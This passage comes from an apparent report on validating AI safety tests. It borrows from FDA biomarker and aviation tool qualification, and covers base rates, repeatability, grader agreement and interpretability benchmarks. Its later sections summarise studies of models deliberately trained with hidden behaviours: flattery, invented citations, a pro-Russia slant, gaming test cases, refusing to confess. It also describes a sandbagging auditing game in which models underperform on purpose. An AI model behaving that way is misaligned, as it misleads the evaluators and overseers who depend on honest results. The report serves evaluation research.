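| Heartbeat suppression | Proof that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths | A randomised trial that counts deaths | Years |
| Duke predictors | Correct data and a fixed model | An independent rerun of the locked model on original records and fresh samples | Weeks |
| Hair comparison | The rate at which different people's hairs look alike | Blind comparisons of hairs from known people | Months |
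| Bite-mark comparison | Agreement on what counts as a bite | Several examiners judging the same injuries separately | Weeks |
| Saliency maps | Evidence that the map depends on the model | Randomising the weights and redrawing the map | Hours |
| Sparse autoencoder features | An advantage over simpler tools, and a stable meaning across kinds of text | A comparison with a linear probe on unfamiliar data | Weeks |
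| OpenAI's text detector | A stated decision that its error rates could support | A calculation of false accusations in a realistic pile of essays | Minutes |

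## Stating the context of use and setting the evidence required

If OpenAI had written a context-of-use statement for its text detector, it would have had to name a decision that the error rates could support. A test of an AI model needs a longer statement than the single sentence the FDA asks for with a biomarker, because more can vary. Two teams running what they call the same test may write different prompts, give the model different software and put in different amounts of effort. The developer may also replace the model within months.

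### The fields of the statement

Outside the FDA's formal programmes, even biomarker developers have no shared template for a context-of-use statement. *Enhancing biomarker validation by defining what 'enough' looks like* (Buntz, 2025) suggests treating the statement as a specification that fixes the population, sample handling, the cut-off and the meaning of an indeterminate result. For an AI test, the statement needs at least eight fields.

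A statement of the context of use needs to include separate entries for the safety claim that the test result will support and the decision that somebody will base on it, because one result can inform several decisions. A low score on a biology test might justify releasing a model, or it might only justify postponing a more expensive study.

The claim also determines what the developer has to prove about the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses developers who use a harmless stand-in task to rule out a dangerous ability. This argument works only if a model that fails the stand-in must also fail the dangerous task. If the model could reach the same outcome in another way, a low score proves little. A developer who uses the stand-in only as a warning sign has to prove much less, because a high score only needs to be a good reason to investigate further.

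The statement must then name the class of models it covers and the conditions of access and elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their elicitation when the worry is misuse by people, because developers can give testers an advantage over outsiders. Testers might work with a version that has had no safety training and retrain it for the task, while the public gets only monitored access. If the testers still fail, outsiders probably will too. This argument does not apply to harm that a model might do by itself, because testers would then have to find the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that testers have found it.

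The statement then gives the tool's version and settings, the cut-off, and how unclear results are handled. Unclear results matter more for AI than it may seem, because a model may refuse to answer a biology question even though it knows the answer. A team that scores refusals as wrong answers can therefore underestimate what a cautious model knows.

The eighth field lists excluded uses. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) is a rare example of an AI safety paper that states them. Its 18-item benchmark tests, for instance, whether a model obeys a command that appears only inside quoted text. Reynolds offers the benchmark for finding faults in test items, graders and named model set-ups, and rules out using it to certify a model for deployment, rank vendors or give a general safety score.

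The three statements in the table, including their numbers, are invented, and no laboratory or government has adopted them. The biology benchmark is a set of questions about laboratory work. The red-teaming protocol is a fixed procedure that skilled testers follow to try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The probe is a linear probe trained to detect deception. The decision that the benchmark informs involves an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

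| Field | Biology benchmark | Red-teaming protocol | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't give a novice substantial help with the laboratory steps of making a dangerous pathogen | With its safeguards on, the model withholds detailed help with ten listed harmful tasks | Monitoring finds most conversations in which the model deliberately misleads a user |
| Decision | Whether to release the model without an uplift trial | Whether the safeguards are good enough for public release | Which transcripts staff read first |
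| Class of models | Text models trained with up to three times the computing power of any model in the validation study | Chat models running behind the developer's filters | One named model, and retrained versions of it that pass a local check |
| Access and elicitation | No safety training, extra training on biology, web search, best of ten attempts | 20 testers, 40 hours each, with a paying customer's access | Activations from normal use, with no elicitation |
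| Version and settings | Question set 2.1, kept private, with a fixed answer key | Protocol 1.3, with a fixed grading guide | Training data, layer and weights all frozen |
| Cut-off | Clear if the top of the 95% confidence interval is below the average score of biology graduates | Fail if a tester gets usable help on any listed task and a second tester can repeat it | The score that only 1 in 1,000 honest transcripts exceeds |
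| Unclear results | No result if the model refuses more than 2% of questions | Count as a failure if two outside experts disagree | Send transcripts with missing readings to a reader |
| Excluded uses | Claims about expert users, or about a model acting alone | Claims about stolen copies, or about methods of attack invented later | Declaring a model honest, or replacing random checks of transcripts |

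### How the FDA ties evidence to risk

After the fields are filled in, someone must still decide how much evidence each statement needs. For biomarkers, the FDA matches the evidence to the stated use. According to DiMe, a digital-medicine society, the FDA has no fixed number for how closely a biomarker must track the outcome.

The FDA has gone further for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a medicine. Here the AI is the measuring tool, so it corresponds to the benchmark or probe in the table, not to the model under test.

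The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer and the context of use, then assesses what the FDA calls model risk. It plans how to show that the tool is credible enough for that level of risk, carries out the plan, and records the results along with any departures from the plan. Finally, the company or the FDA determines whether the tool is adequate for its context of use.

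Model risk combines the tool's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI camera system checks whether each vial of a medicine contains the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the camera system's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

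Under this scheme, the biology benchmark is high risk if it is the only thing that could stop a dangerous model from being released. If the laboratory also runs an uplift trial, the risk falls to medium, as with the vials. It would not fall further, because the FDA rates the consequence regardless of the tool, and a mistaken release is just as harmful however many tests preceded it.

When the risk is higher, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail about how the company built and tested the tool, but it sets no numerical pass marks. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the tool, and every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If a person works with the tool, the company should evaluate the two together. For the probe, that means counting how many misleading transcripts the readers identify, since a reader who has seen hundreds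 of false alarms may dismiss a correct alarm.

When the evidence falls short, the company can do more validation, add data or controls, change its modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use. Without improving the tool, it can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on it. This works for the vials because direct measurements of a sample don't have the camera's faults. A second biology benchmark, however, might well share the faults of the first. A model that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on tests, could do so on both.

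The FDA issued the guidance in January 2025 and has not finalized it. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, updated in 2026, still describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as pending. Even a final version would be a recommendation that companies need not follow. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

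The draft status matters less because the FDA described the approach as consistent with how its staff were already reviewing applications. The FDA (2026) used the idea again in August 2026, when it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposal rates a device by how independently it acts and how consequential an error would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that structure.

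### Tool qualification levels in aviation

The FDA leaves both ratings to the judgement of the company and its reviewers, whereas aviation regulators use a lookup table. DO-178C is the main standard for software that runs on aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for the tools used to write and check that software. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets companies use both to show that they meet its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). According to the tool vendor Rapita Systems, a tool needs qualification when it does a job DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

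The standard sorts aircraft software by how severe a failure would be, from level A, the most severe, to level D. The tool then gets a tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest.

| What could go wrong with the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It inserts an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
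| It misses an error, and the developer has dropped or reduced other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It misses an error, but the other checks remain | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row is the most useful for AI. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that aviation relies on several checks in a row, each of which may catch what the others miss. A tool that lets a developer remove one of these checks has to meet a higher standard, TQL-4, if the software is at level A or B. The developer then has to describe everything the tool does and verify that the description is correct. A biology benchmark that lets a laboratory skip an uplift trial is similar to such a tool, because it also replaces another check.

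Pothon also explains that a company without the evidence for TQL-4 can still use the tool at TQL-5, but the result then counts only towards the check that the tool itself performs. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be to report the benchmark score and still run the uplift trial. A tool with incomplete evidence therefore still has a legitimate use, and a scheme with several tiers of recognition could build on this.

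DO-330 would not be enough for AI tests, though. Most of its requirements concern whether the tool meets its specification, which suits a program that checks code against a written coding standard. No comparable standard exists for how much biology a model must know before it becomes dangerous, so a flawlessly engineered benchmark could still measure the wrong thing. The bottom row of the table is also lenient, even for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. That is reasonable when many other checks remain, but an AI laboratory may have only a few.

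### What a clear result is worth

Neither framework converts a tool's error rates into what a decision-maker needs, the probability that a model has a fault after the tool has cleared it. That probability depends on the tool's sensitivity, its specificity (the share of models without the fault that it correctly clears) and the base rate (how common the fault was to begin with).

Suppose a laboratory uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 2,000 models, of which 100 (5%) have the fault. The tool flags 90 of the faulty models and misses 10. Of the 1,900 sound models, it clears 1,805 and wrongly flags 95. A cleared model therefore has about a 0.6% chance of having the fault (10 in 1,815). But 95 of the 185 flagged models are sound, so about half of all flags are false.

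For a base rate *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the general formula is:

P(fault, given a clear result) = *p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

| Share of models with the fault | Chance that a cleared model has it | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 85% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5% |

The tool is the same in every row. At a base rate of 5%, it would work well for deciding which models to investigate, because the laboratory could find 90 of the 100 faulty ones by examining only 185. But a flag would be a poor reason to withdraw a model from customers without further checks, since about half of those withdrawals would be mistakes. If half of all models have the fault, a flag is usually right, but nearly one in ten cleared models is faulty, a risk few people would accept when releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

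The base rate for a new frontier model is a matter of judgement, because there aren't 2,000 such models to count. It may also rise quickly. If a developer's last model scored just under the cut-off and the next one is much stronger, 50% may be a better starting point than 5%. A context-of-use statement for a tool that clears models should therefore give the range of base rates over which a result that clears the model is good enough.

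Lowering the risk from 50% to 1% would take a sensitivity of about 99% if specificity stayed at 95%. To show that sensitivity with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to run the tool on roughly 300 different models known to have the fault, and the tool would have to detect it in all of them. Researchers can measure error rates by building faulty models on purpose, but 300 is a lot to build. Adding a second tool with the same error rates would take less work. It would bring the risk down from 9.5% to 1.1% if the two tools' mistakes were unrelated, but would not lower it if both tools missed the same models.

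The base rate is much lower for the probe in the table. Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts contain deliberate deception. At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the probe would catch 90 of them but also flag about 50,000 honest transcripts, far too many to read. The stricter cut-off in the table would reduce the false flags to about 1,000, but it would also miss more deception. If sensitivity fell to 60%, readers would find 60 real cases among about 1,060 flagged transcripts. Those transcripts would be worth reading, but the 40 missed cases show why the statement forbids using the probe to declare a model honest.

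Overall accuracy can hide all of this when the fault is rare. In Reynolds's pilot, an AI grader judged 54 outputs, and its exact agreement with his labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1% depending on the type of label. Most outputs had nothing wrong with them, so a grader that always gave the most common answer would have done about as well. On the outputs Reynolds had labelled as safety risks, the grader's exact agreement was zero. We can't conclude much about AI graders in general from such a small pilot, but it is a good reason to ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

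The arithmetic also assumes that these error rates stay the same across groups, but sometimes they change a great deal. In May 2025 the FDA cleared a blood test that helps doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease from the ratio of two proteins. Buntz describes a study that applied the cleared cut-offs to two groups. Among 101 participants in a research cohort, the test had 99% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Among 252 patients at an ordinary memory clinic, sensitivity was 100% but specificity was 23%. A different base rate could not by itself explain the drop, because specificity is measured only among people who don't have what the test is meant to detect. Buntz suggests that sample handling may have contributed, since one of the proteins is unstable. With cut-offs chosen in-house, specificity in the clinic group was 79%.

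### A method, or a method paired with a model

A benchmark or probe could lose accuracy in the same way when a laboratory uses it on a new model. Whoever qualifies the tool has to decide whether to qualify the method in general or only for particular models.

An experiment on saliency maps, or heatmaps, suggests that the pairing of model and method matters. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image classifiers to recognise lung diseases on chest X-rays. They drew heatmaps for each classifier at an early and a late stage of training and measured how much the two maps overlapped, with 1 being a perfect match. They used only the 2,430 images that all three classifiers got right at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not explain a change in the maps.

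| Classifier | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looked the most stable with one heatmap method, and DenseNet201 with the other. The difference was larger for some diseases. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the heatmap method, and they want companies to name it when they submit such claims to regulators.

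That conclusion is sound, but the evidence is narrower than the title suggests. Elangovan and Ting call the result a complete reversal, yet ResNet50V2 came last with both methods and only the top two changed places. They tested two methods on three image classifiers and no language models. Stability also doesn't establish accuracy, because the classifiers were still learning between the two stages. A heatmap that changed may have reflected a real change in the classifier, and one that stayed the same may have missed it.

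The most cautious response would be to qualify every pairing of method and model separately. But a laboratory would then have to prove its tools again for each release, much as drug companies do when they argue for a biomarker one drug at a time, and the main benefit of qualification would be lost. Qualifying a method for all models would take less work but would repeat the mistake of the memory clinic, where a cut-off that worked in one group failed in another.

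A better unit to qualify is a method for a stated class of models, with a short local check that each new model must pass before anyone relies on the result. DO-330 divides the work in a similar way. As Pothon explains, the tool's developer verifies the tool against its requirements, and each user then tests it in the environment where it will run. The FDA asks for a comparable check from companies that measure GLDH with their own assay.

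The local check would differ from tool to tool. A benchmark's questions can be reused unchanged on a new model, but the elicitation methods may not work on it, so the laboratory could first check that they bring out the model's known abilities on harmless biology tasks. Two models represent the same idea with different activations, so the laboratory has to train a new probe for each model. A body could qualify the method for making probes, which consists of the training data, the procedure and the score that each new probe must reach on known examples. Red-teamers attack every new model from scratch, so their local check would mostly test the people, for instance by seeing whether this year's testers can still break a system with known weaknesses.

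## Checking that a test gives repeatable results

Suppose a laboratory releases a model because it scored only 60% on a biology benchmark. The laboratory is assuming that the model would score about 60% again the next day, and that another team would get about the same result. C-Path checked this kind of repeatability for GLDH by measuring samples repeatedly and recording how much the results varied. Analytical validation takes more work for an AI test because many choices in its set-up can change the score.

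Repeating a test reduces only some errors. If a model answers inconsistently, the average of many runs settles near the right value. But if the answer key is wrong, every run contains the same mistake, so the score can be stable and still wrong.

### The guidance available in 2026

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests, and in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared. An international group of government institutes still linked to the draft when it completed its own guidance in July.

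That guidance is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) described the document as the network's first of its kind.

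The network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It leaves out red-teaming, agent tests, uplift studies and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to do something rather than whether it can. It also leaves out how to build a test and interpret the results. Only the biology benchmark, of the three invented tools in the previous section, falls within its scope, and a laboratory would still have to work out what the score means for a release decision.

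NIST has started on one of the gaps. In November 2026 it released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments due by 22 February ("SI" apparently stands for superintelligence). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. Tests built that way may suit their purpose better, but each would need its own validation.

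### What moves a score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Evaluators can turn the randomness setting down to zero, but the network warns that some variation remains, for example because of how a provider groups requests for processing. It advises running each question several times. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) suggests that a few runs can be enough. Its method analyses all the questions together, assuming that the model's chances of success on them follow a common pattern. With 5 trials per task, the estimates tracked a reference based on 80. That result is for one fixed system, but evaluators can use the same framework to study other sources of variation.

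The number of attempts also affects what the score means. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. More computing power per attempt usually helps too. The network cites work by the AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often on cybersecurity tasks when given larger computing budgets. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence about how the model would perform for an attacker with a large one.

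Rewording a request can change a test result even when the meaning stays the same. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe testing 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when a request was merely rephrased.

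An agent test also depends on the software around the model, which supplies its tools and sometimes a simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues, whose results Caban (2026) summarises in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with tests with real people, the simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so an average over all the tasks could hide both errors.

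Evaluators can also inflate a score during elicitation by tuning the prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final result, much as reusing samples seems to have inflated MammaPrint's results. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest.

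Leaving the tuning questions out of the final score protects against a flattering result but makes the score less precise. If a model scores 60% on 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. With only 50 questions left for the final score, it is about 14 points. The network notes that very large tests don't need to use such a large share of their questions for tuning. A developer with a small test would do better to tune on a different set of questions.

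Neither the Princeton comment nor the network's guidance quantifies the effect of rewording or extra elicitation, so an applicant for qualification would have to measure both. For example, the applicant could ask five people to write the instructions separately, or give several teams different amounts of time to improve the model's performance, and then compare the scores.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

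Two agents with the same average score can differ in how consistently they solve tasks. A steady agent might always solve the same 70 of 100 tasks, while an erratic agent might have a 70% chance of solving each one. The steady agent would solve 70 tasks in all five of five runs, but the erratic agent would do so for only about 17.

A company that wants an agent to handle bookings would prefer the steady agent, because the company can learn which tasks not to give it. But if the tasks are dangerous, the erratic agent is more worrying, because somebody who can try each task five times would get it to complete nearly all 100 at least once. A test used for a safety claim should therefore report results for each task as well as the average.

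The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to measure this kind of consistency. They combined it with robustness to changed conditions and the agent's ability to predict its own failures into one measure. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but the combined measure improved only marginally. The researchers call the findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. Newer models may differ.

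### Faulty questions and disagreeing graders

Errors in a test can affect some measurements more than others. The Princeton researchers found grading mistakes in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When an agent was confident in a correct answer that was graded as wrong, it looked overconfident. After the researchers removed the tasks known to be misgraded, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks it examined.

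Open-ended answers need a grader, and evaluators often use another language model. NIST lists how to validate these graders as an open question. Evaluators usually compare the model's grades with a person's, but the percentage of matching grades can be misleading when most answers are harmless, as in Reynolds's pilot.

Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 100 answers as dangerous, but only 2 answers are on both lists. They agree on 84 answers, the 2 that both flagged and the 82 that both cleared. That is only slightly more than the roughly 82 they would agree on if each flagged 10 answers at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and in this example it is about 0.1.

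Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic with this correction. He checked his reading against those of three language models, and the four agreed well (an alpha of 0.83). They agreed less on whether each paper had used a suitable statistic. Caban puts the share that had not at about 80%, but it ranged from 61% to 84% depending on the rater. He also chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share in the whole literature may be lower.

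Caban would require an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety risks and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is deployed. The lowest figure comes from Krippendorff, and the other two are Caban's proposals. Raising the standard with the stakes is sensible, and 0.80 is demanding because, in the example, both graders would have to flag the same 9 answers out of 10. But alpha counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally, so it can't replace separate figures for the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

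The network recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a sample of 200 would contain about four, far too few to show how often the grader misses one. To measure the grader's sensitivity, evaluators would need to add a larger set of answers that experts had already identified as dangerous.

### Two error bars for one score

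Even with perfect grading, a score of 60% can either describe how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark or estimate how well it would do on all possible questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

A model's estimated score on a fixed set of questions is often nearly the same as its estimated score on similar questions in general, but the margins of error differ. For example, on a benchmark of 100 questions, a model might have a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 15% chance on each of the other 40, giving an expected score of 60%. If evaluators want to know only about these 100 questions, the only source of error is the model's inconsistency between runs, and they can reduce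 that error with more runs. If they want to know about similar questions in general, they also have to allow for the possibility that these 100 happen to be easier or harder than most.

For *n* questions with *m* runs each, the 95% margins are approximately:

These questions only: 1.96 × √(*W*/*nm*)

The wider class: 1.96 × √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nm*)

*W* is the average variance between runs of the same question, and *B* is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions. In the example, *W* is 0.105 and *B* is 0.135.

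| Test | Margin for these questions | Margin for the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 run each | ±6.4 points | ±9.6 points |
| 100 questions, 10 runs each | ±2.0 points | ±7.5 points |
| 1,000 questions of the same mix, 1 run each | ±2.0 points | ±3.0 points |

The bottom two rows both use 1,000 answers, but spreading them over more questions gives a much better estimate for the wider class. With 100 questions, no number of runs would bring that margin below 7.2 points.

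The choice of interval could change a release decision. A model passes the invented biology benchmark if the top of the 95% confidence interval for its score is below the average score of biology graduates. Suppose the graduates average 65%. With ten runs per question, the model passes under the narrow interval, which ends at 62%, but fails under the wide one, which ends at 67.5%. The claim is about helping novices with laboratory work in general, so the laboratory should use the wide interval.

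NIST's preferred way of estimating these quantities is a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = ability − difficulty

An AI model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 1, and a 27% chance if its ability falls short by 1. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each AI model but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a larger population. This lets it separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

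Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the method gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it needs more assumptions. The analysis also showed differences that averages hide. One set of models scored about 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, but did much better on some table questions than on others. For the table questions, extra questions would therefore add more than extra runs.

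The method can't correct for a poor choice of questions. The wider margin is valid only if the questions resemble a random sample of the class they represent, and people who write tests tend to choose questions they can grade. If nobody wrote a question about handling living cells, for instance, the margin doesn't account for how well the model would answer one.

### One test, several teams

These calculations also assume that the team ran the test properly. An inter-laboratory trial checks this by having several teams run the same test on the same model without consulting each other. Suppose five teams each run it twice and get the following scores.

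| Team | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 62% |
| B | 60% | 61% |
| C | 62% | 60% |
| D | 61% | 63% |
| E | 48% | 49% |

Each team's two scores differ by no more than 2 points, so each could reasonably think its result was precise. Only comparing the teams reveals that something is wrong at team E, whose software might, for example, be cutting off long answers. An organiser could hold one round with written instructions and another with shared code. If the scores are much closer together in the second round, the written instructions are not specific enough.

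The network's institutes have experimented with joint testing since November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. For a qualification decision, the most useful result of such an exercise would be how much the teams' findings differed, published with the settings each team used.

A more limited comparison is possible when an outside group reruns a developer's test. The research group Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using one model per developer. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch got 84.8%. The developer's and Epoch's scores were 71.1% and 70.7% for Qwen 3, and 48.6% and 51.3% for Mistral Large 2407.

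These are close, but Epoch's standard errors were 2.6 or 2.7 points. A gap of about 5 points could have arisen by chance, so the comparison would probably have missed a moderate difference in method. Multiple-choice questions are also easier to run the same way twice than an agent test with its own software and simulated customers.

### Hidden questions

Several teams can agree on a score that is too high if the model saw the questions during training, which evaluators call contamination. The effect on the score depends on the model and the test. A developer could estimate it by writing new questions of equal difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private. It also warns that models may look up the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

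NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in 2026, a programme that keeps test data away from developers. Organisations contribute unpublished datasets with a task to perform, and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST (2026) plans to publish the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and its later phases depend on capacity and on how many organisations take part.

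AITE's first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so it does not yet test for dangerous capabilities. But it shows how a public body could hold the test questions. In its *FAQs*, NIST says it will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

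Keeping a test's questions secret prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. The Princeton researchers could correct for τ-bench's grading errors because they had access to the tasks. A body that qualifies a hidden test would need independent experts to inspect the questions confidentially, and it could publish old questions once it had replaced them.

A test could pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing, because repeatability is not evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. In the review of agent benchmarks that Caban cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. It would presumably get the same score on every run and in every laboratory, even though that score doesn't reflect any ability to book flights.

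## Testing interpretability tools on models with known hidden behaviour

An interpretability tool reads a model's internal activations to infer what the model represents or intends. It can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a probe meant to detect deception might respond only to apologetic wording. To find out what a tool detects, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, which they rarely have with ordinary models.

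To test an interpretability tool, researchers train a model to have a known property, such as a secret preference. This is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. They then give the tool to investigators who don't know what the property is, and score what the investigators find. If some models in the test have no hidden property, the score can count false positives as well as misses.

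Many of these tests use probes, which are trained to detect one thing, such as lying, and sparse autoencoders, which give investigators a list of features to search. They also use activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tool set-ups on 56 copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. These include always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each model either on chats that demonstrate its behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then trained it not to confess to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave four versions of every behaviour.

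The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it listed ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each test model in each set-up.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It uses a second AI to write many varied opening passages, which the model under test continues as plain text rather than in the usual chat format. The next two best tools also used only prompts. Activation oracles beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while sparse autoencoders helped little on average. A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models often confessed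 to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

These averages depend heavily on how the researchers built the models. The best tool's 58% success rate averages about 85% of runs on models trained on documents and an implied 31% or so on those trained on chats. On the hardest quarter of the models, which combined training on chats with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers chose this mixture of models, and nobody knows which part of it a future frontier model would resemble.

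Some tools also produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only fitted the test cases. The autoencoder showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. When the agent had to write the opening passages for the text completion tool itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs and did no better overall than with chat alone. The automated version worked better largely because it wrote these passages for the agent.

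A body that qualified such a tool would therefore have to specify who or what uses it, as the FDA did when it qualified AIM-NASH for use with a pathologist who checks its scores. Newer agents are more capable than Haiku 4.5 and might use the same tools better. They would probably also do better with chat alone, so each tool's benefit could rise or fall.

AuditBench can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The test models also need checking. *AuditBench* came with a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than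 the unmodified Qwen did. Only 7 passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other 6 may not have made a mistake. AuditBench's main results, which use Llama models, are more reliable because all of those models showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama.

### Underperformance and unspoken awareness of tests

Hidden underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine a dangerous-capability evaluation more directly than flattery would. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, that set two teams of researchers against each other. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, while the rest performed normally but could have harmless quirks. The second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying the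 prompts and applying deception probes. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every underperformer and at most 50% to every normal model, and support each accusation with clear evidence.

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than they could expect from tossing a coin. They identified one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly classified all three ordinary models as underperforming. The probes correctly flagged one underperformer but also gave false positives, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

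The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Retraining was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer from the test, both underperformers showed their full ability. Some of the ordinary models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

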